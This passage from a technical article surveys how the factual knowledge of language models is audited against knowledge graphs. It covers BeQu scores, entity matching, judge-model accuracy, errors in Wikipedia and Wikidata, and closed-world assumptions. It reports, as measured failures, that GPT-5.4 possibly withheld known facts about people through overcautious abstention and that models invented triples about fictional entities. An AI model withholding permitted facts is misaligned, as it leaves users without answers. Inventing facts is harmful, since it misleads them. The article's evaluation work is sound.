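For their first set of entities, Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 random titles from Wikipedia. They kept only articles with at least 2,000 characters whose subjects had at least ten statements in Wikidata. They also had Llama 4 Scout rate each subject from 1 to 5 for how informative, unambiguous and suitable it was, and excluded any with a rating below 3. The second set has 100 entities from each of ten categories, such as people, events and plants. For the third, they made up 100 entities, including the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of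 Future Events.

The reference for each real entity is its Wikipedia article plus up to 20 web documents. Llama 4 Scout turned the article and short excerpts from the web results into triples. The checking then goes in both directions:

- For precision, software finds the ten passages in the reference that are most relevant to a model's statement, and the judge model bases its verdict on them.
- For recall, the judge receives a triple from the reference and decides whether it follows from the full list of triples that the model gave for that entity.

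The judge is Google's Gemma 4 26B, which agreed with people 83% of the time in a small check. Giordano and Razniewski tested each model on 500 entities five times and sampled 1,000 triples per run in each direction. They first picked an entity at random and then one of its triples, so that entities with many triples would not dominate the score.

The table gives the average results from September and October 2026.

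| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Triples per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.378 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.370 | 70.9% | 25.0% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.370 | 39.3% | 34.9% | 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.356 | 52.8% | 26.9% | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.345 | 58.2% | 24.5% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.328 | 60.2% | 22.5% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.323 | 59.6% | 22.2% | 19 |
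| Mistral Large 3 | 0.307 | 46.9% | 22.9% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.296 | 37.5% | 24.6% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.292 | 61.2% | 19.2% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.234 | 73.2% | 14.0% | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.232 | 52.3% | 14.9% | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.222 | 21.7% | 22.8% | 41 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.220 | 33.1% | 16.6% | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.207 | 64.8% | 12.4% | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.192 | 22.3% | 16.9% | 33 |
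| Gemma 3 12B | 0.162 | 16.4% | 16.1% | 52 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.160 | 82.7% | 8.9% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.117 | 44.5% | 6.7% | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.086 | 18.7% | 5.6% | 16 |

Small differences in rank mean little. The top three models are effectively tied, and the next seven form a second group. Larger models generally did better, with some exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scored below the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

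No model combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, but it gave only four triples per entity and covered 9% of the reference. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall and gave 45 triples per entity, but the reference supported only 39% of them. Longer lists did not always cover more of the reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered more with 13 triples per entity than Qwen did with 60.

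The best recall was only 35%, and Giordano and Razniewski conclude that models are limited mainly by what they leave out. Recall also depends on the size of the reference. The 20 web documents contained about 41% of the information in 200 documents, and a larger reference would probably lower recall by adding obscure details and raise precision by confirming more of what the models said.

The prompt suggests how many facts to list, which may also hold recall down, so Giordano and Razniewski varied that number in a separate experiment. Raising it from 5–10 to 33–66 for popular subjects, and from 1 to 3–7 for obscure ones, increased GPT-5.4's recall from 20.7% to 27.9% but lowered its precision from 65.9% to 53.7%. Suggesting even more facts did not raise recall further, so the suggested numbers account for only part of the missing facts.

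**Reasoning effort**, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, had a large effect on one of the three models they tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

| Effort | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.8% | 17.2% | 0.277 |
| Medium | 61.2% | 24.7% | 0.352 |
| High | 54.2% | 30.6% | 0.391 |

The F1 scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro varied by less than 0.03 across reasoning effort levels. The main ranking used medium effort for all reasoning models that had the setting. At high effort, Opus 4.6 scored higher than the other two did at any level, so the order at the top depends partly on the effort level used.

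Opus 4.6 gave no statements for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort, but only 15 at high effort. The weights were the same, so the model had not learned anything new about the other 75. Some of the extra statements may be guesses, since the share that the reference neither confirmed nor contradicted rose from 24% to 41%. But the share it contradicted stayed at about 5%, and recall nearly doubled, so many of the additions were correct.

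An auditor can match a model's statements to Wikidata more easily if the model uses Wikidata's relations. Imposing a schema made models more precise but less informative. When Giordano and Razniewski gave GPT-5.4 a list of permitted Wikidata relations, its precision rose from 54.9% to 74.2%, but its recall fell from 24.6% to 12.7%. Asking it to follow Wikidata's style without a list had a smaller effect, with 59.7% precision and 19.6% recall. They found a similar pattern with Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing things on web pages. A fixed list brings back some of the availability bias that open extraction is meant to avoid, because the model can only state the kinds of facts that somebody listed.

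A model may also use relations that are not on the permitted list. GPT-5.4 kept to the list at least 98% of the time, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so 78% of the time for Wikidata and 59% for Schema.org. The best prompt also differed between models. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.112 with the GPTKB prompt and 0.191 with LMCRAWL's, whereas GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek did better with GPTKB's. Since the main ranking uses the GPTKB prompt for every model, it probably understates Llama 4 Scout's performance.

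All three models tested on the ten fields did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 entities in any other field. Its recall on people was 13.5%, but its precision was 69.1%, about the same as in the other fields. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model was deliberately abstaining, perhaps because its safety training discourages statements about individuals.

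The scores can't show whether GPT-5.4 withheld facts about people that it could have stated, correctly declined to guess, or did some of both. People picked at random from Wikipedia may be more obscure than events or scientific concepts. DeepSeek V3.2 did try to answer questions about people, and its precision on them, 28.7%, was its lowest in any field, which suggests that they are hard for models generally.

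The models should have returned only empty lists for the 100 non-existent entities. Instead, GPT-5.4 stated 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 stated 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout stated 617 about 91. DeepSeek invented facts about fewer entities than Llama did but wrote about 45 triples for each, compared with Llama's 7 or so. The instruction to return an empty list for unknown subjects is therefore unreliable, because models sometimes leave out subjects they know something about and sometimes describe things that don't exist.

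### Silence does not show ignorance

Open extraction measures what a model states unprompted by specific questions. A fact may be missing because the model lacks it, because the model left it out, or because the model was never asked about it. To find out why crawls differ, Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 entities that appeared in their first Babylon crawl but not in the second. Five were in the second crawl under slightly different names. The other 15 were never queued, usually because the second crawl had not reached the entity that led to them in the first. None of the 20 was missing because the model returned an empty list when asked about it.

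How much a model states can also change from one version to the next. In an additional experiment with 200 entities and a different judge, Giordano and Razniewski ran BeQu on nine OpenAI models. The F1 score rose from 0.192 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.507 for GPT-5.5, but it dropped from 0.453 for GPT-5.1 to 0.284 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine, 86%, but a recall of only 17%. Giordano and Razniewski attribute the drop to a more conservative style. This fits the high precision better than a large loss of knowledge between the two versions, which is unlikely.

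For these reasons, Hu and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what a model knows. That is reasonable for true statements that the model repeats when asked again, but less so for a count of everything in a single crawl, because that count includes errors, inventions and lucky guesses.

An auditor can still learn a lot from a model's open-ended answers, especially about errors that nobody would have thought to test. But for each missing fact, the auditor should record whether the model was asked about the entity, and if so, whether it returned an empty list or listed other facts. Targeted questions can then help explain the omission. For the 32 people with empty lists from GPT-5.4, an auditor could ask for each person's occupation or country, in several wordings, and compare the accuracy with that of guessing from the name. If GPT-5.4 does much better than guessing, it had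 knowledge that it didn't list. If it does no better, it more likely lacked the knowledge, at least of the facts in those questions.

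## Deciding whether a statement and the graph disagree

If GPT-5.4 and the reference name different architects for the Conner House, the disagreement has four possible causes. The auditor may have matched the statement to the wrong house or the wrong relation, the judge may have misread the evidence, the reference may contain an error, or the model may be wrong. Only a mistake by the model is evidence of a false belief, so the auditor has to rule out the other three causes before reporting a false belief.

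### Matching names to things

Exact name matching rejects correct answers such as "PSG" for "Paris Saint-Germain FC", and accepting similar text doesn't solve this. In an example from El Hamdani and colleagues, the reference lists the owner of a Paris Metro station as "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)", which the wrong answer "Paris" resembles more closely than the correct answer "RATP Group" does. In an earlier test on legal questions, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 7.8% with exact matching and 60.1% with handwritten rules that allowed for different wordings, so exact matching caused more than half of its apparent shortfall from a perfect score.

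One name can also refer to several things. Working out which one it means is called **entity disambiguation**. The makers of GPTKB 2.0, the collection of statements from GPT-5.1, did this without any outside list of identifiers. When a new name comes up, the procedure that Hu and colleagues designed has four steps:

1. Software finds the five entities in the collection whose names are most similar to the new one.
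2. GPT-5-mini receives the name, the triple it came from, and the five candidates with a short description of each. It picks a candidate, answers "none of the above" or says that it is unsure. If it picks a candidate, the new name becomes an alias of that entity.
3. After "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new entity.
4. GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name. If none of them matches, the new entity gets its own identifier.

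For example, one triple gives "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The collection already had an entry for Munich, but it described the capital of Bavaria. The triple makes clear this Munich is a film, so the film got a separate entry.

Step 4 is needed for names that many entities share. The collection has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", so a list of five candidates can easily omit the right one. Hu and colleagues also built a smaller collection with a single round of matching and checked 200 of the matching decisions. Of 100 entities that should have been new, the software had wrongly merged five with existing ones. In the other 100 cases, where a merge was correct, 22 of the entities had duplicates elsewhere in the collection.

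They then checked 100 decisions of each kind in the full collection by hand:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merging two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merging two different names | 91% |
| Keeping apart two entities with the same name | 100% |
| Keeping apart entities with different names | 95% |

The last figure may be slightly too high, because the check covered only the 20 most similar names for each entity. The accuracy is good, but the software merged names 5.7 million times while exploring the first 500,000 entities, so an error rate of just 2% would mean 114,000 wrong merges.

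One wrong merge involved two women named Eleonora Gonzaga. One was the mother of Guidobaldo II, Duke of Urbino, and the other married a Holy Roman Emperor about a century later. If an auditor compared facts about the mother with a graph's entry for the empress, nearly every date would look like a false belief.

Matching entities by name alone can greatly overstate a model's errors. When Hu and colleagues treated every distinct name in GPT-5.1's statements as a separate entity, they counted 365 members of the Eurozone. After disambiguation they counted 30, while the actual number is 21. They attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments. Both counts used the same statements, so the matching produced nearly all the surplus members. The totals don't show whether all 21 real members are among the 30, so an auditor would still have to check the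 list.

People and programs that check triples also need to know what each name refers to. In Hu and colleagues' evaluation, judge models labelled 92.8% of 1,000 triples true when given a description of the subject, but only 80.0% without one. If a triple states that Steven Spielberg directed Munich, a judge that takes Munich to be a city has good reason to reject it. However, GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, and reading them may make a judge too willing to accept the same model's triples. GPT-5.1's accuracy on these triples is therefore probably above 80.0% and may be below 92.8%.

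### Matching relations

Relations cause similar trouble. In GPTKB v1.5, the earlier collection from GPT-4.1, software merged relations with similar names after the crawl. It merged "founder" with "founder of", which point in opposite directions, so the collection lists some companies as founders of the people who founded them.

Ghosh and colleagues examined random triples from this collection until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct:

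- 32 triples (64%) had the wrong object, usually something related to the right one.
- 9 (18%) had a subject that did not exist, was ambiguous or was very obscure, such as a British Army officer named John Stewart who died in 1811.
- 9 (18%) had a dubious relation, probably because of errors in the merging.

In one of the dubious relations, the television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, which is the series' identifier in IMDb, an online film database. GPT-4.1 had probably stated the identifier correctly, and the software then replaced a sensible relation with a meaningless one.

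So up to 36% of the apparent errors may not be the model's. The sample is small, so the true share of dubious relations could plausibly be from 10% to 31%. An auditor can easily guard against this by keeping the model's original words next to the cleaned-up triple.

GPTKB 2.0 handles relations somewhat better. In manual checks, 89% of the relations it merged belonged together, and 91% of those it kept separate were different. GPT-5.1 tends to put part of a fact into the relation's name, as in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75 km). A graph is unlikely to have a relation just for distances to Dresden, so an automatic comparison would fail even if the distance were right.

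### Looking a statement up

Once the auditor has identified the entities and the relation in a statement, a database query can determine whether the graph agrees with it. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried this on facts that GPT-4.1 wrote in Prolog, a programming language for logical statements. The facts were about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. For 76 of them, software searched Wikidata for the names and checked whether the relation held between the entries it found.

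Thirty-six of the facts matched Wikidata. Wikidata had no matching information for 13, and the software could not handle the relation in one. The remaining 26 appeared to contradict Wikidata, but when Garrido-Merchán and Puente inspected these by hand, 24 were false alarms. In one case, the search for "Hamlet" returned the 1948 film, so the software could not confirm that Shakespeare wrote the play. An auditor who trusted the automatic verdicts would have reported 26 errors when the model had made at most two among those facts.

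Garrido-Merchán and Puente put the corrected accuracy at 96.8% (60 out of 62), leaving out the 14 facts that Wikidata didn't settle. Their breakdown by relation adds up to slightly different totals, but it shows roughly where lookup works. Wikidata confirmed 20 of 21 years of birth and death, but only 9 of 18 statements about authorship and, because a book can have many editions, only 5 of 11 about publication dates. It confirmed none of the nine statements about who influenced whom, a subject it has little information on.

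Anyone can repeat a lookup and get the same verdict from the same version of the graph, but lookup is rigid. In response to one of El Hamdani and colleagues' questions, a model said that the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of marble. The reference answer was "Tuckahoe marble", so the model's answer was marked wrong, although a person would see that the two agree and the reference is only more specific.

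### Using a judge model

A judge model can recognize that "marble" and "Tuckahoe marble" are compatible, but it also makes mistakes. BeQu's judge, Gemma 4 26B, agreed with people only 83% of the time, although Giordano and Razniewski had chosen it from seven candidates partly for its high agreement. They checked 200 triples, half for precision and half for recall. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 88%.

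People also disagree with each other. When two of GPTKB 2.0's makers labelled the same 100 triples, they agreed on 90. The triples and labels differ from those behind the earlier figures, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 100% agreement is not a realistic target for a judge.

An overall agreement rate doesn't show which verdicts the judge confuses, and this matters to an auditor looking for false beliefs. BeQu's judge marked 4.7% of GPT-5.4's statements as contradicted. If it wrongly gave this verdict to 3% of the statements that the reference doesn't contradict, those mistakes would account for 2.9 percentage points, more than half of the total. A judge that disagrees with people 17% of the time could easily make that many of these mistakes.

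A comparison of three judges on GPTKB 2.0 suggests that this is a real danger. All three judged triples without the subject's description. Llama 4 Scout used web search queries built from a fixed template, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own queries.

| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
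| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The judges roughly agree on how many triples are true, but Llama called 14 times as many false as Gemini did. Llama never used the label "plausible" and seems to have called statements false when it merely failed to confirm them. Hu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to be able to write its own searches. They may well be right, but the judges are also different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of writing searches from the effect of the model.

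The 80.0% figure for triples without descriptions is the average of these three judges. The share of false triples also rose, from 0.5% to 7.7%, nearly all because of Llama. When a description is missing, a good judge seems to be left uncertain, while a poor one reports an error. Before relying on a judge, an auditor should have people check a sample of each of its verdicts, especially "contradicted", which is rare and has the most serious consequences.

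### Errors in the reference

YAGO limits what kinds of things a relation can connect and how many objects a subject can have. According to El Hamdani and colleagues, these limits remove about 28% of Wikidata's triples. For example, Wikidata lists "independent politician" as the party of some politicians, although it is not a party, and lists a fellowship of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences as an award.

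That 28% is not Wikidata's error rate, because many of the removed triples are true in substance and only break a rule about form. Constraints also miss many real errors. They can catch a birthplace that is a book, but not one that is the wrong city. The outdated entry that placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos breaks no such rule, because Los Gatos is a town and a company can have its headquarters in a town.

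Wikidata's classes are poorly organized, which makes it harder to accept answers that are correct but more general than the graph's. If a model calls someone a scientist and the graph has "physicist", an auditor could use the class hierarchy to confirm that physicists are scientists. But Suchanek and colleagues found 47 pairs of classes in which each is a subclass of the other, such as "method" and "technique". *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge graphs, found Paris under 60 classes, including "object", "unit" and "seat". A rule that automatically accepts any of the graph's broader classes would therefore accept odd answers, such as that Paris is a seat.

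Wikipedia, the source of DBpedia and of BeQu's main reference articles, also contradicts itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that conflicted with them. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The real rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

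When two statements conflict, at least one is normally wrong. If the contradictory facts in Wikipedia formed separate pairs with one false fact in each, about 1.7% of Wikipedia's facts would be false, plus any errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions from prominent articles. Just over half were conflicts between numbers, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by one, often in a year.

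This problem also affects established tests such as FEVEROUS, which uses Wikipedia to label claims as supported or refuted. Semnani and colleagues estimate that other evidence in Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims FEVEROUS labels as supported. In one FEVEROUS example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title to 1492. A model that gave either year could be marked as supported or contradicted, depending on which evidence the auditor used. BeQu sensibly instructs its judge to answer "undecided" when passages conflict, but this only works if the ten passages the judge receives include both sides.

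### FactCheck: using models to check graphs

If graphs contain errors, language models might help to find them. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, built a test called FactCheck to measure how well they do this. It has 13,530 facts from three collections in which the correct verdicts are known:

- FactBench has 2,800 facts, of which 54% are true. Its makers produced the false ones by altering true ones.
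- The YAGO sample has 1,386 facts. Crowdworkers judged 99% of them correct.
- The DBpedia sample has 9,344 facts about 1,092 relations. At least three people checked each fact, and 85% were correct.

The figures for YAGO and DBpedia are also among the few direct estimates of how often a graph is wrong. The DBpedia figure comes from the October 2015 edition, and an algorithm helped choose the facts it is based on, so it may not apply to DBpedia as a whole or to its current version.

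Shami and colleagues tested Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. All five are now well behind the leading models. They compared four ways of asking:

1. A **direct question** simply asks whether the fact is true.
2. A **structured prompt** specifies the form of the answer, and the software asks again if the model doesn't follow it.
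3. A **structured prompt with examples** adds a few facts with correct verdicts.
4. **Retrieval** gives the model passages from web pages.

For retrieval, a model turns the triple into a sentence and writes up to ten questions about it. The software searches Google for the sentence and the three most relevant questions, collecting up to 100 results for each. It discards pages from the graph's own source, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia, and selects passages from the ten most relevant documents that remain. The full collection contains about 2.1 million documents.

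The four smaller models also voted on each fact. A fact was labeled true if at least three voted "true", and a larger model or GPT-4o mini broke ties.

The table gives F1 scores for recognizing true facts and, after the slash, false ones. In the voting rows, GPT-4o mini broke the ties.

| Method | FactBench | YAGO | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, direct question | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
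| Gemma 2, structured | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.81 / 0.37 |
| Gemma 2, structured with examples | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.35 |
| Gemma 2, retrieval | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.79 / 0.38 |
| Vote, structured with examples | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.02 | 0.81 / 0.38 |
| Vote, retrieval | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.02 | 0.80 / 0.39 |

Retrieval helped a great deal on FactBench, where GPT-4o mini's score for true facts rose from 0.52 to 0.91. On DBpedia, it lowered Gemma's score for true facts and barely improved its score for false ones. A program that called every DBpedia fact false would score 0.26 on false facts, so 0.38 is a modest score.

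The scores for false facts in YAGO are close to zero. Errors are so rare there that even a fairly accurate judge produces far more false alarms than real discoveries, and the same will happen in any audit where contradictions are rare. Shami and colleagues instead blame a bias towards answering "true", which does not seem to fit their results. A model that always answered "true" would score above 0.99 on YAGO's true facts, but Gemma with retrieval scored only 0.92. Its scores imply that it rejected roughly 190 correct facts and caught about three of the 14 or so false ones.

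Voting across several models made the results steadier but rarely beat the best single model, because the models shared much of their knowledge and often made the same mistakes. Retrieval reduced ties from 14–26% of facts to 6–9%, but part of this agreement may come from the models reading the same passages. An auditor who uses several models therefore can't treat their verdicts as independent.

### When the model is wrong

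Sometimes the disagreement comes from the model's mistake, not from a problem with the statement, the verdict or the reference. GPT-4.1 named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, he represented the 17th and died in 1901. Most of the 32 wrong objects in their sample were near misses like this, which can be hard to notice without a reference.

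An auditor can find some of the model's errors without a graph by asking about a symmetric relation, such as marriage, in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that GPT-4.1 had stated in only one direction and asked it for the other. It named the expected spouse 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time and made something up in the rest. They take this to mean that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric. It could also be another case of models recalling a fact in one direction but not the other. Either way, if the model's two answers about a marriage conflict, at least one needs checking, whatever Wikidata contains. The auditor should allow for people who have married more than once.

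Breaking errors down by subject quickly leads to small samples. In Ghosh and colleagues' automatic check, 17.5% of GPT-4.1's statements about locations and 27.3% of those about politics were false. They suggest that the model reflects polarized political debate. But the politics figures match three false statements and eight true ones, so they may rest on as few as 11 triples.

Some statements are wrong only because they are out of date. GPT-4.1's collection includes 232 deaths in 2024, but very few from June onwards, when its training data ends. If the model's output lists someone who died in 2025 as alive, the statement is false, but it matches what anyone could have known when the training data ended. Recording such cases separately is useful because newer training data would probably fix them, whereas the McKinley error has another cause.

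### How many disagreements are the graph's fault

Suppose that a graph is wrong about 2% of facts and a model about 10%, that each question has one right answer, and that the two make their errors independently. Among 1,000 facts, one would expect:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Graph right** | 882 | 98 |
| **Graph wrong** | 18 | 2 |

If the graph and the model give different answers in the two cases where both are wrong, they disagree on 18 + 98 + 2 = 118 facts. In 18 of these, or about 15%, only the graph is wrong. The model agrees with the graph on the other 882 facts, so its measured accuracy is 88.2%, slightly below its true accuracy of 90%.

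As models improve, errors in the graph account for a larger share of the disagreements. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, as the graph is, then only the graph is wrong in about half of the disagreements. The share also rises when the graph is less accurate. With the 15% error rate of the DBpedia sample and a model that is wrong 10% of the time, only the graph would be wrong in 57% of the disagreements.

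Errors in matching and judging add more false alarms. If they turn 3% of the 882 correct agreements into apparent contradictions, they would add about 26 cases, more than the graph's own errors do. The model would then be wrong in only 100 of the 144 apparent contradictions, or 69%.

### Errors that the model and the graph share

The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the graph's, but models and graphs are often built from the same source. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, and BeQu uses Wikipedia articles as part of its reference. If the model and the graph both got the same wrong year for the Duke of Châtellerault's title from Wikipedia, the audit counts the error as a supported statement.

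Suppose the graph still has 20 errors in 1,000 facts and the model still has 100, but 15 of them are the same errors. The model is right about the other five facts that the graph has wrong, and its remaining 85 errors concern facts that the graph has right. This leaves 90 disagreements, and the graph is wrong in five of them, or 6%. Disagreements look like more reliable signs of model error than before, but the audit misses the 15 shared errors. It also puts the model's accuracy at 91%, above the true 90%, whereas the estimate was too low when the errors were independent.

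FactCheck discards pages from the graph's own source, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Other websites copy from Wikipedia, and a copied error looks like independent confirmation. A judge model may also have learned the same error in training. Sources that don't depend on Wikipedia are better evidence, such as a company's filings for its headquarters or a parish register for a date of birth.

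Auditors naturally focus on statements that contradict the graph, but checking these won't reveal errors that the model and the graph share. To estimate how common shared errors are, an auditor also has to draw a random sample of the statements that the graph supports and check them against independent sources.

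## What a missing entry means

BeQu's reference left more than a quarter of GPT-5.4's statements undecided, and the model's precision depends heavily on whether those statements count as errors. Auditors therefore need to justify how they treat missing entries.

### Three rules for an absent triple

Let *G* be the set of triples in a graph, and let (*s*, *r*, *o*) be a triple that is not in *G*. The table applies three rules to Yann LeCun's US citizenship, a fact that was once missing from Wikidata.

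| Assumption | Verdict on (*s*, *r*, *o*) | (LeCun, citizen of, United States), when *G* lists only France | The same triple, when *G* lists no citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | False | False | False |
| Open-world | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Local closed-world | False if *G* contains (*s*, *r*, *o*′) for any other object *o*′, otherwise undecided | False | Undecided |

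If the graph lists only France and the model gives a different correct answer, an auditor who uses the closed-world or local closed-world assumption will report that answer as a false belief. The open-world assumption avoids this mistake, but on its own it can't reveal any errors. For example, the graph places the Conner House in Michigan, but the claim that it is in Oklahoma would still be undecided. To call that claim contradicted, the auditor has to add the rule that a house stands in only one state.

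Reiter (1977) named and formally defined the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. In one of his examples, an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so a user can conclude that the flight doesn't connect those cities. In another, a database covers four teachers and three students, with four entries for who teaches whom. Under the open-world assumption, the question "Who does not teach student B?" gets no answer, because the database contains only positive facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers who have no entry with B. Explicitly recording every pair in which the teacher doesn't teach the student would add eight negative entries to the four positive ones.

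Reiter stressed that this shortcut requires complete knowledge of the domain. He thought most applications met that condition. An airline's own timetable does, but Wikidata does not.

He also showed that the assumption can make a database contradict itself. Suppose the only entry is "Ann or Ben teaches the class". Neither "Ann teaches the class" nor "Ben teaches the class" follows from it, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the entry. A database of simple triples doesn't have this problem because triples can't express "or".

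### Where the local rule works

The local closed-world assumption became popular among people who build and extend graphs. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Vault*, used it at Google to check triples that software had extracted from the web. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other objects for the same subject and relation. If Freebase had no object for that subject and relation, they left the triple out.

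A year earlier, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, in *AMIE*, had used the same idea under the name "partial completeness assumption". AMIE is a program that finds rules in a graph, such as that the husband of a child's mother is usually the child's father. To tell good rules from bad ones, it needs examples of false predictions, which graphs rarely contain. Galárraga and colleagues compared two measures of a rule's reliability:

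- Closed-world confidence = predictions found in the graph ÷ all predictions.
- Partial-completeness confidence = predictions found in the graph ÷ predictions for which the graph lists at least one object.

Suppose a rule predicts that each of 100 people has the same citizenship as a parent. The graph confirms 40 of these predictions, lists only a different citizenship for 10 people, and lists none for the other 50. Closed-world confidence counts the 50 missing entries as errors, so it is 40%. Partial-completeness confidence leaves them out, so it is 40 out of 50, or 80%. An auditor makes the same choice when deciding whether a model's precision should include statements that the graph neither confirms nor contradicts.

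Whether the local rule is reasonable depends on how many objects a relation normally has. Galárraga and colleagues measure this with

functionality = subjects that have the relation ÷ subject–object pairs that have it.

If a graph lists 1,010 birthplaces for 1,000 people, the functionality of "place of birth" is 0.99, and the few extra birthplaces are probably errors. If it lists 2,500 languages for 1,000 people, the functionality of "languages spoken" is 0.4. The local rule is safe for dates of birth and capitals, and usually for other relations with a functionality near 1. But a high value can result from missing entries. A graph that lists only one language per person gives "languages spoken" a functionality of 1, however many they speak, so an auditor should also consider what the relation means.

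Galárraga and colleagues argue that the local rule is reasonable even for relations with many objects if the graph comes from a single source, because such graphs usually have either all of a subject's objects for a relation or none. Nickel and colleagues consider the rule valid for "born in" but not for "starred in", because a graph may list only a film's main actors. Their caution seems right for Wikidata, where different volunteers may add a person's awards one at a time.

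For an audit, this suggests choosing a rule for each relation:

- The closed-world assumption suits short lists that someone keeps complete, such as the members of the Eurozone.
- The local closed-world assumption suits place of birth. The closed-world assumption would not, since most people in Freebase had no recorded birthplace, although its schema made one mandatory.
- The open-world assumption suits awards, languages spoken and film roles, where one recorded object is weak evidence against another.

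Even for birthplaces, the local rule marks a true but less specific answer as false, such as "Poland" when the graph lists Warsaw.

### How missing facts distort rankings

Filtered ranking can't remove correct answers that are missing from the graph. Suppose the graph lists only France for LeCun's citizenship, although he is also a US citizen, and a model ranks the United States first and France second. France stays at rank 2 because the filter doesn't remove the United States, so its reciprocal rank is 1/2 instead of the 1 it would get with a complete graph. A model that ranks France first and Canada second gets the full score, even though it ranks a wrong answer above the United States.

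Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, found a more extreme case. They asked a link prediction program which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test data had two answers, swimming and sailing, and both ranked fifth after filtering, giving an MRR of 20%. The four answers above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, which were also Olympic sports that year. When Yang and colleagues added these and two other missing sports to the correct answers, the MRR rose to 82%.

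They then worked out how large the effect should be in general:

1. A question has *N* correct answers outside the training data. Each is missing from the test data with probability β.
2. The program recognizes each correct answer with probability ℓ, its "strength". It puts the answers it recognizes at the top, in random order.
3. Consider a recorded answer that the program recognizes. Filtering removes the other recorded answers, so its only competitors at the top are missing answers that the program also recognizes. On average there are about ℓβ*N* of these.
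4. With *m* competitors, every rank from 1 to *m* + 1 is equally likely. The expected reciprocal rank is therefore (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*m* + 1)) ÷ (*m* + 1), in which the sum grows only logarithmically.
5. Multiplying by ℓ, the chance that the program recognizes the recorded answer at all, and averaging over *m* gives

MRR ≈ [ln(ℓβ(*N* + 2)) + 0.577] / [β(*N* + 1)].

A stronger program identifies more of the recorded answers, but also more of the correct answers missing from the graph, which compete with the recorded ones. These two effects largely cancel, so the score rises only with the logarithm of the program's strength.

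With *N* = 43 and β = 0.35, as in one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the formula gives an MRR of about 0.17 for a program that recognizes half of the correct answers and 0.22 for one that recognizes all of them. A perfect program would therefore get a low score, only slightly higher than that of a program that misses half the answers.

Random variation easily hides such small differences. Yang and colleagues calculate that if two programs with strengths near 0.7 differ by 0.05, a test needs at least 1,140 questions to keep the risk of ranking them in the wrong order to 5%. If they differ by 0.01, it needs at least 28,500.

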